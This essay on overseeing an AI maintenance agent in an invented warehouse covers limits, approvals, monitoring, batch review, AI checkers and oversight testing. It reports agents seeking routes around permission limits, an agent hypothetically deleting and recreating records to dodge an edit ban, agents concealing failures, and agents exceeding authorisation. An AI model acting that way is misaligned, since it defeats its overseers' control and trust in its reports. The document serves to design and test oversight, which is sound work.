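A supervisor who receives a near-miss alert has one output to judge, but the maintenance agent in the hypothetical warehouse proposes or takes 400 actions a shift, and most of them take effect before anyone reads them. The company can supervise the agent by combining five arrangements: limits set beforehand, approval of selected actions, live monitoring with a way to stop the agent, later review in batches, and a second AI that checks the first and calls a person when necessary.

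### What changes when the AI acts

Amazon Web Services' *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* points out that agents carry out sequences of actions at machine speed. Security Management's *The Authority Gap* describes agents in aerospace and defence that used to suggest maintenance schedules and now carry out actions on factory floors and in logistics networks.

When an agent takes a series of actions, one mistake can affect later steps. Suppose the maintenance agent reads forklift 7's hour meter as 40 hours since the last brake measurement, when the true figure is 140. It ranks the truck's inspection as low priority, gives the workshop slot to forklift 12 and cancels an order for brake pads. Each step makes sense given the one before, so a reviewer who saw only one would probably approve it. Postponing the inspection would need a mechanic's approval, but the agent never proposes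 that. When the inspection is due, the workshop has no free slot and no brake pads.

Longer sequences of steps are also more likely to contain an error. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step plan has an 82% chance of containing no error (0.99²⁰). The agent's speed makes it harder for people to step in. For example, a faulty software update might lead it to change 50 bookings in a minute.

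Agents can also do things nobody asked for. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their own agents had gone beyond what people had authorised.

### Limits set beforehand

A limit works however fast the agent acts, and nobody has to be watching. The safety manager could restrict which tools the maintenance agent uses, for example by letting it write to the workshop calendar but not open the lock that keeps a truck with a brake fault parked. She could restrict where it leaves trucks, so that it never leaves one in front of a fire exit. She could also limit it to $500 an order and 20 changes in any ten minutes. Limits on amounts need a cap on the total as well, because 30 orders of $490 would cost $14,700 without any single order exceeding its limit.

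Agents may look for ways around a limit. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, described an agent that has to upgrade a database and becomes fixed on deleting and recreating it (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*). If it finds that it lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to get the same result. He says that telling the agent why the action would do harm works much better, but he gives no figures. Amazon also sets a maximum level of access for each agent, prohibits certain destructive actions, and generates narrower permissions for each task.

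The maintenance agent could get around a ban on editing inspection dates by deleting a truck's record and creating a new one with a later date. The company should therefore protect the result it cares about, for example with a separate program that parks any truck whose brakes nobody has inspected by the due date. In the hour-meter example, this program would take forklift 7 off the floor even though every earlier step had gone wrong.

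Limits on what an agent can do cannot prevent harm from actions they allow, or harm that nobody foresaw. They also depend on correct information. A rule that trucks need an inspection every 150 hours offers no protection if the agent has the wrong figure for the hours.

#### The case for oversight in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reacting to what a system does, the form of oversight most discussions assume, is not enough for agents. Reviewing every action removes the autonomy that made the agent worth using, but someone who reviews only overall patterns may recognise harm after it has happened. They propose that the person responsible should also set a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, consisting of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision to a person. After the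 agent has acted, the person inspects the results and revises the agenda.

The proposal builds on Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring gets harder as automation increases, so Baum and his co-authors shift more of the supervisor's work to planning and teaching before the agent acts, and to learning afterwards.

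They also explain why an agent needs more explicit instructions than an employee. A new mechanic learns from training and conversation that safe brakes matter more than a full fleet, and a manager can ask whether he understands why. Nobody can rely on an agent to learn this without being told. Their example is a self-driving car that responds correctly to each pedestrian and junction but doesn't account for the passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The maintenance agent could similarly follow every booking rule and still leave vehicles with worn brakes in use.

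An agenda for the agent might include these entries:

- Never release a truck with a brake fault.
- Spend no more than $2,000 a shift.
- When keeping trucks available conflicts with keeping their brakes safe, put the brakes first.
- Stop and call the mechanic if two records of a truck's hours differ by more than 10%.

The last entry could have caught the misread hour meter, provided that the second record came from somewhere else.

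Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the warehouse, the safety manager might forget to write the rule about hours, a programmer might enter 100% instead of 10%, the agent might break the rule, or the person reviewing the logs might miss the violation. Finding out which failure happened shows who has to fix it.

They argue that whoever sets the agenda should answer for the outcome, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. In the invented warehouse, this would be the safety manager, who sets the limits, rather than the night supervisor on duty. The argument is philosophical, and no trial supports it. They acknowledge that an agenda may create an illusion of control. This risk seems serious, because a long list of rules can look thorough while omitting the hazard that matters. But the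 argument that some of the work must be done before the agent acts is convincing for any agent that acts faster than people can read.

### Approval of selected actions

If the shift supervisor spends 30 seconds on each of the agent's 400 actions, approval takes 200 minutes, or 42% of an eight-hour shift. Suppose 20 of the actions are hard to reverse. If the supervisor approves only those and spends three minutes on each, six times as long as before, approval takes 60 minutes.

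The 400 quick checks probably don't catch most mistakes, and if they did, the saving would not be worthwhile. The likely reason is approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Brandwine warned in June 2026 that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but becomes less careful after weeks of false ones. Shortcuts become normal when nothing bad follows from them. This is one engineer's judgement, but measurements of a coding agent support it.

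#### How people approve a coding agent's actions

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. It used to ask its user for permission before many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

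The testers stopped only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a mechanic who knows the drivers might do much better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that users can do without approval requests. Still, the decline during a session is worrying for a supervisor who would reach 50 requests in the first hour of her shift.

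In ordinary use, people approved 97% of the permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point turned off the requests, either altogether or for a type of command. If a company asks its supervisors for too many approvals, they may similarly switch on automatic approval, leaving the agent with fewer checks than the safety plan assumes.

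Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of the individual requests. A plan may be easier to judge because it shows where the steps lead. It also gives people more to disagree about, including matters of taste, so the difference does not prove that they catch dangerous mistakes more often in plans. In the warehouse, a mechanic who saw the week's workshop plan could notice that forklift 7 was missing, which a request to book forklift 12 would not show him.

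#### What the 20 approvals miss

Suppose four of the agent's 400 actions in a shift are harmful, and one of those four is among the 20 that need approval. If the approver catches 80% of harmful actions when she has three minutes to review each action, she stops an average of 0.8 harmful actions per shift. To match that, a supervisor who checked all 400 would have to catch 20% of the harmful ones, which is more than the testers managed even at the start of a session. If she caught half, she would stop two per shift, and checking everything would be better, at least by this count. The better choice therefore depends on how attentive people remain, which the company can measure.

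Either way, some harmful actions get through. With selective approval, three of the four never reach a person, so limits have to cover them. The table gives examples.

| Harmful action | Why nobody has to approve it | Limit that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a brake inspection's workshop slot to another job | Anybody can change the booking back | The agent cannot reassign slots reserved for safety inspections |
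| Orders brake pads that do not suit the truck | The supplier accepts returns | The agent can order only parts the manufacturer lists for that truck |
| Merges reports of two separate brake faults | A mechanic can separate them again | The truck stays parked until a mechanic has tested for every fault originally reported |
| Parks 15 trucks in an hour for minor faults, so the remaining drivers have to hurry | A parked truck hurts nobody | After five trucks, the agent calls the supervisor and may park more only for serious faults |

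All four seem harmless or easy to undo when considered separately. Large studies of agents also consider actions separately. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of how customers use agents through its programming interface, but it had to examine actions one at a time and could not reconstruct how they combined. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. That figure omits harm from several reversible actions that build on one another. It is also not a good estimate for a warehouse, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the activity, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

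Somebody also has to decide which 20 actions need approval. If the agent classifies actions as reversible or irreversible, an irreversible action that it misclassifies can go ahead without approval. The company should instead list the types of action that need approval beforehand and have separate software hold them until a person approves or rejects them.

For actions that need approval, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends giving the reviewer enough context and a set time to answer, and having someone else take over if the reviewer is unavailable. In the warehouse, the three minutes cover reading the record and deciding, but not a brake test, so a request to release a truck may have to wait an hour for the mechanic to test the brakes.

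### Live monitoring with a stop

A supervisor watching the agent can notice odd behaviour that no rule covers, such as ten trucks heading for a workshop that holds three, and stop the agent. Stopping it should freeze new changes while keeping faulty trucks parked. She cannot prevent an action that is over in a second, and a plausible mistake such as the misread hour meter looks the same on her screen as normal work.

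If the supervisor checks the screen only every 20 minutes, an average of ten minutes will pass before she can see a mistake made at a random moment. At its usual rate, the agent takes about eight more actions in that time. After a faulty update it might take hundreds, but a limit of 20 changes in ten minutes would hold it to about 20 and give her time to use the stop button.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to rely more on this kind of monitoring than beginners do. In Anthropic's February study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users, according to the website jc-aiwiki. They may have learned to let routine work pass and step in when something looks wrong. They may also give the agent harder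 tasks, which need more correction. The figures do not show how many interruptions were needed, or how often users should have interrupted but didn't.

Supervising several machines adds further problems. In *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026) draw on work with emergency services and power-plant security staff to recommend that an operator be able to set limits for a whole group of drones and still inspect or take over a single one. Their prototype divides a spoken or written command into smaller tasks, and the operator previews and approves the drones' movements before they begin. They warn that strong alerts can improve short-term performance but narrow the operator's attention to one problem at the expense of the rest.

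They also point to the change of shift, when the next person needs to know what the system has done, why exceptions occurred and what remains unresolved. In the warehouse, a night supervisor who takes over at 22:00 sees only that forklift 7 is in use. She should also get a note that the agent cancelled the order for the forklift's brake pads at 15:00. Their article is a position paper and does not test whether these features prevent accidents.

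### Review in batches afterwards

Batch review is the best chance to find harm that builds up over many actions. At the end of a shift, the supervisor could look at the other 380 actions grouped by truck, along with each truck's state at the start and end of the shift. For forklift 7, she would see a lost workshop slot, a cancelled order for pads and an inspection due on Friday. Together these are alarming, although each looked harmless alone. If she sees them on Tuesday, she can still fix the problem before the inspection.

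The sooner an AI's decisions could cause harm, the more often the company has to review them. One review per shift is enough for workshop bookings that matter days later, but useless for a truck's speed, which could cause harm before the next review.

The agent should not write the summary that its human supervisor reviews. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures, and recommends checking an agent's account against the raw log of its actions. In a warehouse, for example, ordinary software can compile the list of changes from the databases. If the agent wrote the summary and had misread a forklift's hour meter, it would mistakenly report that the forklift needed no attention.

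Reviewers can also become less careful with time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code changes written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of each reviewer's experience. The changes did not get smaller, and reviewers approved a smaller share of human-written code over the same period, so they had not become more lenient in general. Calendar time explained little of the rise, which counts against the explanation that the agents were just improving.

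The rising approval rate is consistent with a decline in scrutiny, but reviewers might also have learned which of the agents' recurring behaviors were harmless. Researchers would need to know how many of the approved changes contained mistakes to distinguish between these explanations. A warehouse would need the same information before judging whether a rising approval rate was good or bad.

### AI that checks other AI

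A second AI can check every action. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance did not decline during long sessions. The result strongly supports adding such a checker, but it is weaker evidence for removing people, because the testers were easy to outperform.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the checker. A fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reviews those cases to reduce false alarms. The checker sees the user's requests and the agent's next action, but not the agent's explanations, so that they cannot lead it to a wrong decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

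This version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. If a supervisor told the maintenance agent to "clear the overdue jobs", the checker might similarly let the agent delete an overdue brake inspection.

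Suppose those rates applied to the invented warehouse, with four harmful actions among 400. Each shift, the checker would block an average of 3.3 harmful actions and 1.6 harmless ones, giving a person about five cases to review. But 0.7 harmful actions would still get through each shift, or about two a day. This would be much better than no check, but unacceptable if either of the two could release a truck with worn brakes. There is also no reason to expect the same rates for forklift maintenance, so the company would have to measure its own.

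A person may not catch what the checker misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the checker allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those (5%). The testers saw the same text as the checker. A reviewer who inspected the affected system directly would be a more independent check. Anthropic still advises human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) also tests AI checkers, arranged in tiers with the roles of nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent that reviews a medical case outputs a rating of the case's risk, a confidence level, its reasons and a recommendation on whether to pass the case up. The next tier can accept the case or send it back with comments, and the system can also request a human clinician.

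This arrangement outperformed the alternatives on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised its accuracy in deciding how urgently patients needed care from 40% to 60%. That is still far too low for the system to make such decisions on its own, and results on benchmark questions may not hold for real patients.

The agents had rated most of the cases that the system sent to a human as high or critical risk, and their confidence was often very high. Sending these cases to a human is sensible because an AI can be wrong even when its confidence is high. The warehouse's checker should send the mechanic every proposed release of a truck with a brake fault, even when its reported confidence that the brakes are sound is 99%.

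### How agents can weaken their overseers

All these arrangements leave the difficult cases to a person, and working with an agent may make that person worse at handling them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the more its operator loses the skills and awareness needed to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the irony applies strongly to AI agents. The overseer has to follow a long plan, check sources and foresee consequences while approving a stream of requests. As the agent takes over more of the work, she gets less practice at looking for evidence and questioning conclusions. Beginners may never acquire these skills. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible vicious circle in which a tired overseer approves summaries that are confident and easy to skim, the developer treats her approvals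 as a sign of good work, and training then produces more such summaries.

Much of the cited evidence comes from people writing or coding with AI, and some of it is self-reported, so it does not show how fast a mechanic's skills would decline. How much skill is lost probably depends on which tasks the agent takes over. A mechanic who still removes wheels every day will keep his feel for worn brakes, but a supervisor who has not planned a week's maintenance for a year may struggle to do so when the agent breaks down.

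They propose six groups of remedies. The examples in the table are for the invented warehouse.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The mechanic records his own decision before he sees the agent's proposal |
| Decision design | Only the 20 actions that are hard to reverse need approval |
| Monitoring of the overseer's behaviour | The company checks whether approvals get faster while the approval rate stays the same |
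| Training and exercises | Once a month, the staff plan a day's maintenance without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | Two mechanics alternate between approvals and repairs |
| Role design | The approver's bonus does not depend on how many trucks are in use |

Breaks, rotation and a separation of roles are a good place to start because they keep working even when the overseer's judgement is failing. Monitoring the overseer is riskier because it is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the data to judge performance. If the company rewarded slow approvals, the mechanic could wait before pressing the button.

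Mitchell and her co-authors answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a plan is under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to get used to them. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users is weak evidence that people adapt to some extent. But the testers became less vigilant within a single session, and experience with agents may not prevent that.

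Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but argues that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can make up for an exhausting shift or an unqualified overseer. This argument is persuasive, especially since the experiments with medical advice found little benefit from explanations.

The last objection is that people will not need to watch agents once developers have aligned them, meaning made them reliably do what people want. The authors reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training based on people's ratings cannot correct for overseers who rate badly. A simpler reply for a warehouse is that an agent with perfectly good aims could still misread an hour meter.

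### Combining the arrangements

A May 2026 meeting on AI safety in Singapore between AI companies, government institutes and researchers led to ten principles for managing agents. Under the principle on human oversight, people make structured decisions at defined points, chosen according to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because they cannot approve every step of a long sequence. Oversight combines approvals, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, and people can relax the approvals if an agent proves reliable (the next section covers this decision). Developers must build ways for an agent to pause and ask, and the organisation that uses the agent chooses the combination of oversight methods.

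The principle does not specify how much of each arrangement is enough. The table gives one possible answer for the invented warehouse and shows what each arrangement would do about the misread hour meter. The times are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Person's time per shift | Effect on the misread hour meter |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | None | A reserved slot keeps the inspection on schedule, and a separate program parks the truck if nobody inspects it |
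| Approval of 20 actions | Mechanic, 60 minutes | None, because the agent never proposes a postponement |
| A two-minute look at the screen every hour | Supervisor, 16 minutes | Probably none, because each step looks normal |
| Batch review by truck | Supervisor, 20 minutes | She sees the cancelled pads beside the inspection date |
| AI checker that passes about five cases to a person | Supervisor, 15 minutes | Uncertain, because the agent breaks no obvious rule |

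The total is 111 minutes, a little over half of what approving everything would take, and the supervisor spends only 51 of them. The mechanic's approval takes the most time and does not prevent this mistake, but it is still worth keeping because it protects against a different one, the release of a truck whose brakes have already failed.

The plan also depends on having a mechanic available. If he is ill, the trucks waiting for his approval should stay parked. A supervisor under pressure to get them moving may want to approve the releases herself, so the software should let her do so only if she is qualified to test the brakes.

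## Testing the oversight and changing what the AI is allowed to do

The arrangements for the invented warehouse's maintenance agent rely on assumed figures that nobody has measured, such as an approver catching 80% of harmful actions when given three minutes for each action. The company can check this figure by testing the people and the software together, and it should use the results to decide how much the agent may do without approval.

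*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) places such tests and checklists at opposite ends of a range. The tests can show whether oversight works where people rely on it, but they require expertise in running experiments with people, which few warehouses have. A simple version needs a set of cases with known answers, a stopwatch and some arithmetic.

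### Planting wrong recommendations

A tester can check whether an overseer catches the AI's mistakes by planting some and counting how many the overseer rejects. Airport security has long used this method. *Threat Image Projection*, from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes software that adds images of guns and explosives to X-ray images of carry-on bags, to keep officers attentive and measure how well they detect threats.

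*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for testing AI's judgement in science that can also be used to test people's. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy of it and then changes one thing. In the warehouse, a second mechanic could find a truck whose brake pads have worn to 2 mm, below the 3 mm limit, and lock it out of service. The software then proposes releasing the truck and lists the pads as 6 mm thick. The mechanic reviewing the proposal will catch the error if they take off the wheel, but not if they only read the record.

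Other planted errors should be visible in the record, such as a proposal to postpone an inspection even though the last measurement was 2 mm. If the mechanic catches these but misses the worn pads, he is probably reading the records without inspecting the trucks. As with ordinary advice, the company also needs to count separately the correct proposals he rejects.

A planted case must not be able to hurt anyone. If the mechanic approves the release, his approval should go to a test record, and the truck should stay behind a physical lock that the software cannot open. The tester should tell him the result immediately and remove the false thickness from the system before anyone else uses it. Old video clips are a safer way to test near-miss alerts than a staged near miss. A test of the automatic slow-down needs a dummy in a closed aisle.

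Staff should know in advance that the company plants errors, roughly how often, and who sees the results, but not which cases are planted. They should treat every case as real, because a mechanic who assumes that a strange proposal is "probably a test" might approve one that isn't.

The results are more useful for training than for discipline. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and making sure that rejecting its output does not harm their careers when the company also measures throughput.

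### What 40 catches out of 50 show

Suppose the tester plants one error per shift, and the warehouse's mechanics catch 40 of the first 50 over 17 days. The detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, so the true rate could be reassuringly high or worryingly low. Catching 160 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 74% to 85%. With only 50 errors, the mechanics would have to catch at least 46 to put the lower end above 80%.

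The same uncertainty affects comparisons. If the mechanics catch 45 of 50 after a training course, the improvement could easily be luck. Comparing individuals is even harder. A mechanic who catches 10 of 12 planted errors is not clearly better than one who catches 8 of 12, so the company should pool the results before drawing conclusions.

Even a precise figure may be too optimistic, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A mechanic who sees one planted error among 20 approvals each shift may stay more alert than one who sees a real error once a month. Testers also can't plant errors that nobody has thought of, so they should draw on past incidents and the agent's mistakes.

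The ten missed errors need an explanation because the remedy depends on the cause. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it and whether the available intervention works. If the screen doesn't show the pad measurement, it needs to be improved. If the mechanic doesn't know the limit, they need training. If the "refuse" button doesn't stop a release, an engineer needs to fix it.

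*Known Good, Known Bad* also suggests narrowing down the cause by comparing a neutral request with an explicit request to look for errors. Suppose the mechanics catch 24 of 25 errors when the tester tells them that a batch contains some, but only 16 of 25 in ordinary work. They know how to recognise the errors but are not looking hard enough, so giving them fewer approvals to handle would probably help more than another training course.

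Overseers' own assessments of their performance cannot replace these tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a particular fault.

### Stop drills, workload and recovery

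A stop drill measures how long people and machines take to reach a safe state. In the warehouse, the tester could make the supervisor's screen show ten trucks heading for a workshop that holds three. The clock should start when the fault begins, so that the result includes the time the supervisor takes to notice it. It should stop when the agent can make no more changes.

Some drills should come without warning, as the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Arizona illustrates. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable* (Brown, 2026), the safety driver was watching a video on a phone, and the self-driving car gave no prompt to take over. The same driver would probably have been looking at the road during a drill announced in advance.

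The company should plan around the slow drills rather than the average. If nine drills take two minutes and one takes 11 because the supervisor was in a part of the building with no phone signal, the average is 2.9 minutes, but the agent would have had 11 minutes to make changes during the slow one.

The convention in process plants is to assume that a trained person fails to respond correctly one time in ten. Drills can also test whether the supervisor does at least this well. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 29 successful drills in a row, because a supervisor who failed exactly one time in ten would have a 4.7% chance of passing all 29.

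Some of these tests should take place in the busiest hour of the week, when reviews compete with other work. AI systems with similar accuracy can require very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability with either system, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. At 400 actions a shift, that would be 157 reviews for the first system and 118 for the second.

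Stopping the agent doesn't undo its earlier mistakes, so the company also has to test recovery. The tester could make 20 wrong changes in a copy of the maintenance database and ask the supervisor to find and reverse them. If she reverses 17 in half an hour, whether that is good enough depends on the three that remain, because a missing brake inspection is far more serious than a few wrong label orders. The drill can then lead into the monthly exercise in planning a day without the agent.

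### How little a clean record proves

A few weeks without an accident is weak evidence that an agent needs less supervision, although managers may treat it as enough. If each action has the same independent probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of *n* harmless actions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*, the highest rate of harmful actions that is still plausible at 95% confidence after *n* harmless ones.

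The table applies this to the invented warehouse, where the agent proposes or takes 1,200 actions a day, or 438,000 a year.

| Actions without harm | Time needed | Highest plausible rate of harm | Harmful actions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Less than one shift | 1 in 100 | 4,380 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 days | 1 in 1,000 | 438 |
| 30,000 | 25 days | 1 in 10,000 | 44 |
| 438,000 | One year | 1 in 146,000 | 3 |

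A record of 300 actions without a harmful one is therefore compatible with four harmful actions every shift. Even a full year without a harmful action is compatible with three the next year. These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower, but the record alone cannot show this.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. Without checks, a postponed brake inspection counts as harmless until the brakes fail. Checking 30,000 actions for one minute each takes 500 hours. If the checks detect only 80% of harmful actions, finding none supports a harm rate below about 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

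The conditions also have to be representative. Twenty-five quiet days in February are weak evidence about the December rush, when the workshop is full and half the drivers are temporary. The actions may not be independent either, since one software error could affect every truck of the same model.

Simulation can fill some of these gaps. For example, testers could give the agent 500 invented maintenance records in which the hour meter and the service log disagree, a problem that might arise twice a year in normal use. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) value simulators because they make rare and dangerous events repeatable. But they add that the final evidence has to come from the environment where the system will create risks.

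### From silent trial to bounded action

The company can increase the agent's authority in stages. The Singapore principles allow people to relax approvals for an agent that proves reliable, but the company must decide what counts as proof. Zhu and Cai propose a sequence of tests for AI that controls physical equipment. Testing starts with recorded or simulated data, then moves to real hardware with harmless materials and conservative limits. Next, experts supervise a restricted task under stop conditions they wrote down beforehand, and testers introduce faults such as conflicting sensor readings. Only after that should the system run unattended for longer or on more kinds of equipment.

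The following stages adapt this idea to the maintenance agent. The thresholds are judgements.

| Stage | What the agent does | Conditions for entry | When to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Logs the choices it would make, unseen by the staff on shift | The hazard analysis is complete, and the conventional safety functions work without the agent | The agent slows down or changes a live system |
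| Advice | Shows its choices to staff, who decide and act | A mechanic has checked a month of logged choices, and engineers have fixed the cause of each harmful one | The agent gives a harmful recommendation of a new type |
| Approval | Prepares actions and waits | Mechanics catch at least 46 of 50 planted errors, and the approvals fit into the shift | Detection falls, or the approvals take longer than planned |
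| Bounded action | Acts within fixed limits | The clean record is long enough for the possible harm, the limits block planted violations, and staff can recover without the agent | The agent takes a harmful action, a stop drill fails, or the model or layout changes |

In a silent trial, the agent's mistakes cannot affect the trucks. The trial works well when later events show whether the agent was right. For example, if the agent would have postponed forklift 7's inspection but the mechanic found worn pads, the agent was wrong. The trial works less well for staffing or routes, because the results of advice that nobody followed are unknown. It also cannot show how people will respond to the advice.

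The stages apply to each type of action separately. Reordering labels could move to bounded action within weeks, because a mistake does little harm and is soon noticed. Releasing a truck after a brake fault should stay at the approval stage however good the record looks, for the same reasons that applied when the company first assigned its decisions.

Reducing the agent's authority should be easier than expanding it. The night supervisor should be able to return the agent to the approval stage immediately, but only the safety manager should be able to restore its authority, after finding the cause of the problem. The company also needs enough trained approvers to take the work back. If it has given the mechanic's approval hour to other repairs, the mechanic will not have time to do the approvals.

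### Retesting after a change

Test results apply to the particular combination of software, people and place that was tested. Zhu and Cai analyse an agent as a combination of a model, the software around it, the environment it works in and the person or institution that gives it authority. They cite research in which changing the commands and feedback available to a coding agent affected its performance, even with the same underlying model. A new maintenance screen could therefore invalidate earlier results as easily as a new model could.

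If the supplier updates the model, the company should replay its saved test cases and run the new version alongside the old one without acting on the new version's output. If the warehouse moves its racks, it should repeat the camera and braking tests in the affected aisles. When a new mechanic starts, the company should test him with planted errors, because his predecessor's score does not apply to him.

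Retesting can become impractical. A trial of 30,000 actions takes 25 days, so an agent that its supplier updates every month would be on trial most of the time. The company could insist on fewer updates and the right to keep an old version, but some security fixes cannot be delayed. Limiting what the agent can do, so that safety does not depend on showing such a low error rate, would be better. For example, an agent that cannot release a truck with a brake fault needs a much shorter trial than one that can.

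### The claim that autonomy follows trust

Suppliers describe a quicker route. In *AI in Practice*, an article by a warehouse software vendor, Moore recommends starting an agent as an adviser, with people validating its decisions. "Once trust is established and outcomes are validated", he writes, the system can "smoothly shift to full autonomous execution". He suggests starting with a targeted pilot or an 8- to 12-week diagnostic that uses the company's existing data.

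Starting the maintenance agent with advice is sensible, and 12 weeks would be long enough to collect about 100,000 of its ordinary actions, but too short to collect enough of the rare ones. If two trucks a day need releasing after a brake fault, 12 weeks would give 168 releases. Even if all of them were safe, the true rate of harmful releases could be as high as 1.8%, or 13 a year.

The company's choice of outcomes to validate also matters. Moore reports productivity gains of 9% to 14% and describes an agent that interrupts a forklift driver's low-priority task and sends the driver to another zone so that a sorting machine does not run out of work. In the pilot, the company could confirm that the machine kept running but fail to check whether the extra forklifts caused more near misses in that zone.

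A trial in which an AI agent only gives advice can make the agent look safer than it is, because people filter out some of its mistakes. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are harmful, and the staff reject 16 of those 20. Only four harmful recommendations take effect during the trial, but all 20 would if the agent acted alone. The company should judge the agent by all its recommendations, including those the staff rejected.

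Trust is weak evidence that oversight works. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports a study at Macquarie University in which drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. They were also slower to recognise hazards than people driving manually.

Refineries and chemical plants offer a better model for the same sequence. Many use optimisers, programs that calculate more profitable settings for equipment such as a furnace. In advisory mode, also called open loop, the optimiser displays a new temperature and an operator decides whether to enter it. Engineers compare the optimiser's predictions with what the plant does and correct its mathematical model of the plant. They may then close the loop, so the optimiser sends its settings directly to the control system.

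A closed loop in such a plant gives the optimiser much less than full autonomy. Engineers normally limit how far and how fast it can move each setting, and operators can switch it off and return to manual control. A separate safety system shuts down the furnace if it gets too hot, whatever the optimiser has calculated. In the terms used for the warehouse, this is bounded action backed by a conventional safety function.

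Mistakes are also often noticed sooner in plants than in warehouses. Sensors reveal a wrong furnace temperature fairly quickly, whereas a wrongly postponed brake inspection may go unnoticed for months. This supports letting the AI act without human approval on tasks whose results the company can measure quickly, such as keeping a charging schedule, and waiting longer with the rest.

### Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

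Moore also says that manual interventions fall by up to 94% at sites that use such agents. Bainbridge's irony of automation implies that this should leave supervisors less able to take over when the agent fails, but researchers disagree about how much this effect matters.

One side holds that automation improves performance while it works but makes failures worse when it stops. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, citing their meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, or DOA (Onnasch et al., 2014). With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people were less aware of the situation and did worse when they had to take over.

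The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. This resembles the difference between software that reports worn brakes and software that decides what to do about them. However, most of the experiments used students as participants, and some found no effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the available data could guide the design of complex workplaces in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They then tested how the degree of automation affected licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). More automation did not worsen the crews' handling of failures, and their awareness of the situation increased.

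Wickens and colleagues raise five objections to this experiment:

- The failure was in the plant, such as a valve that did not close, while the automated procedures that helped the crews kept working.
- The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values.
- The crews' own ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.
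- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.
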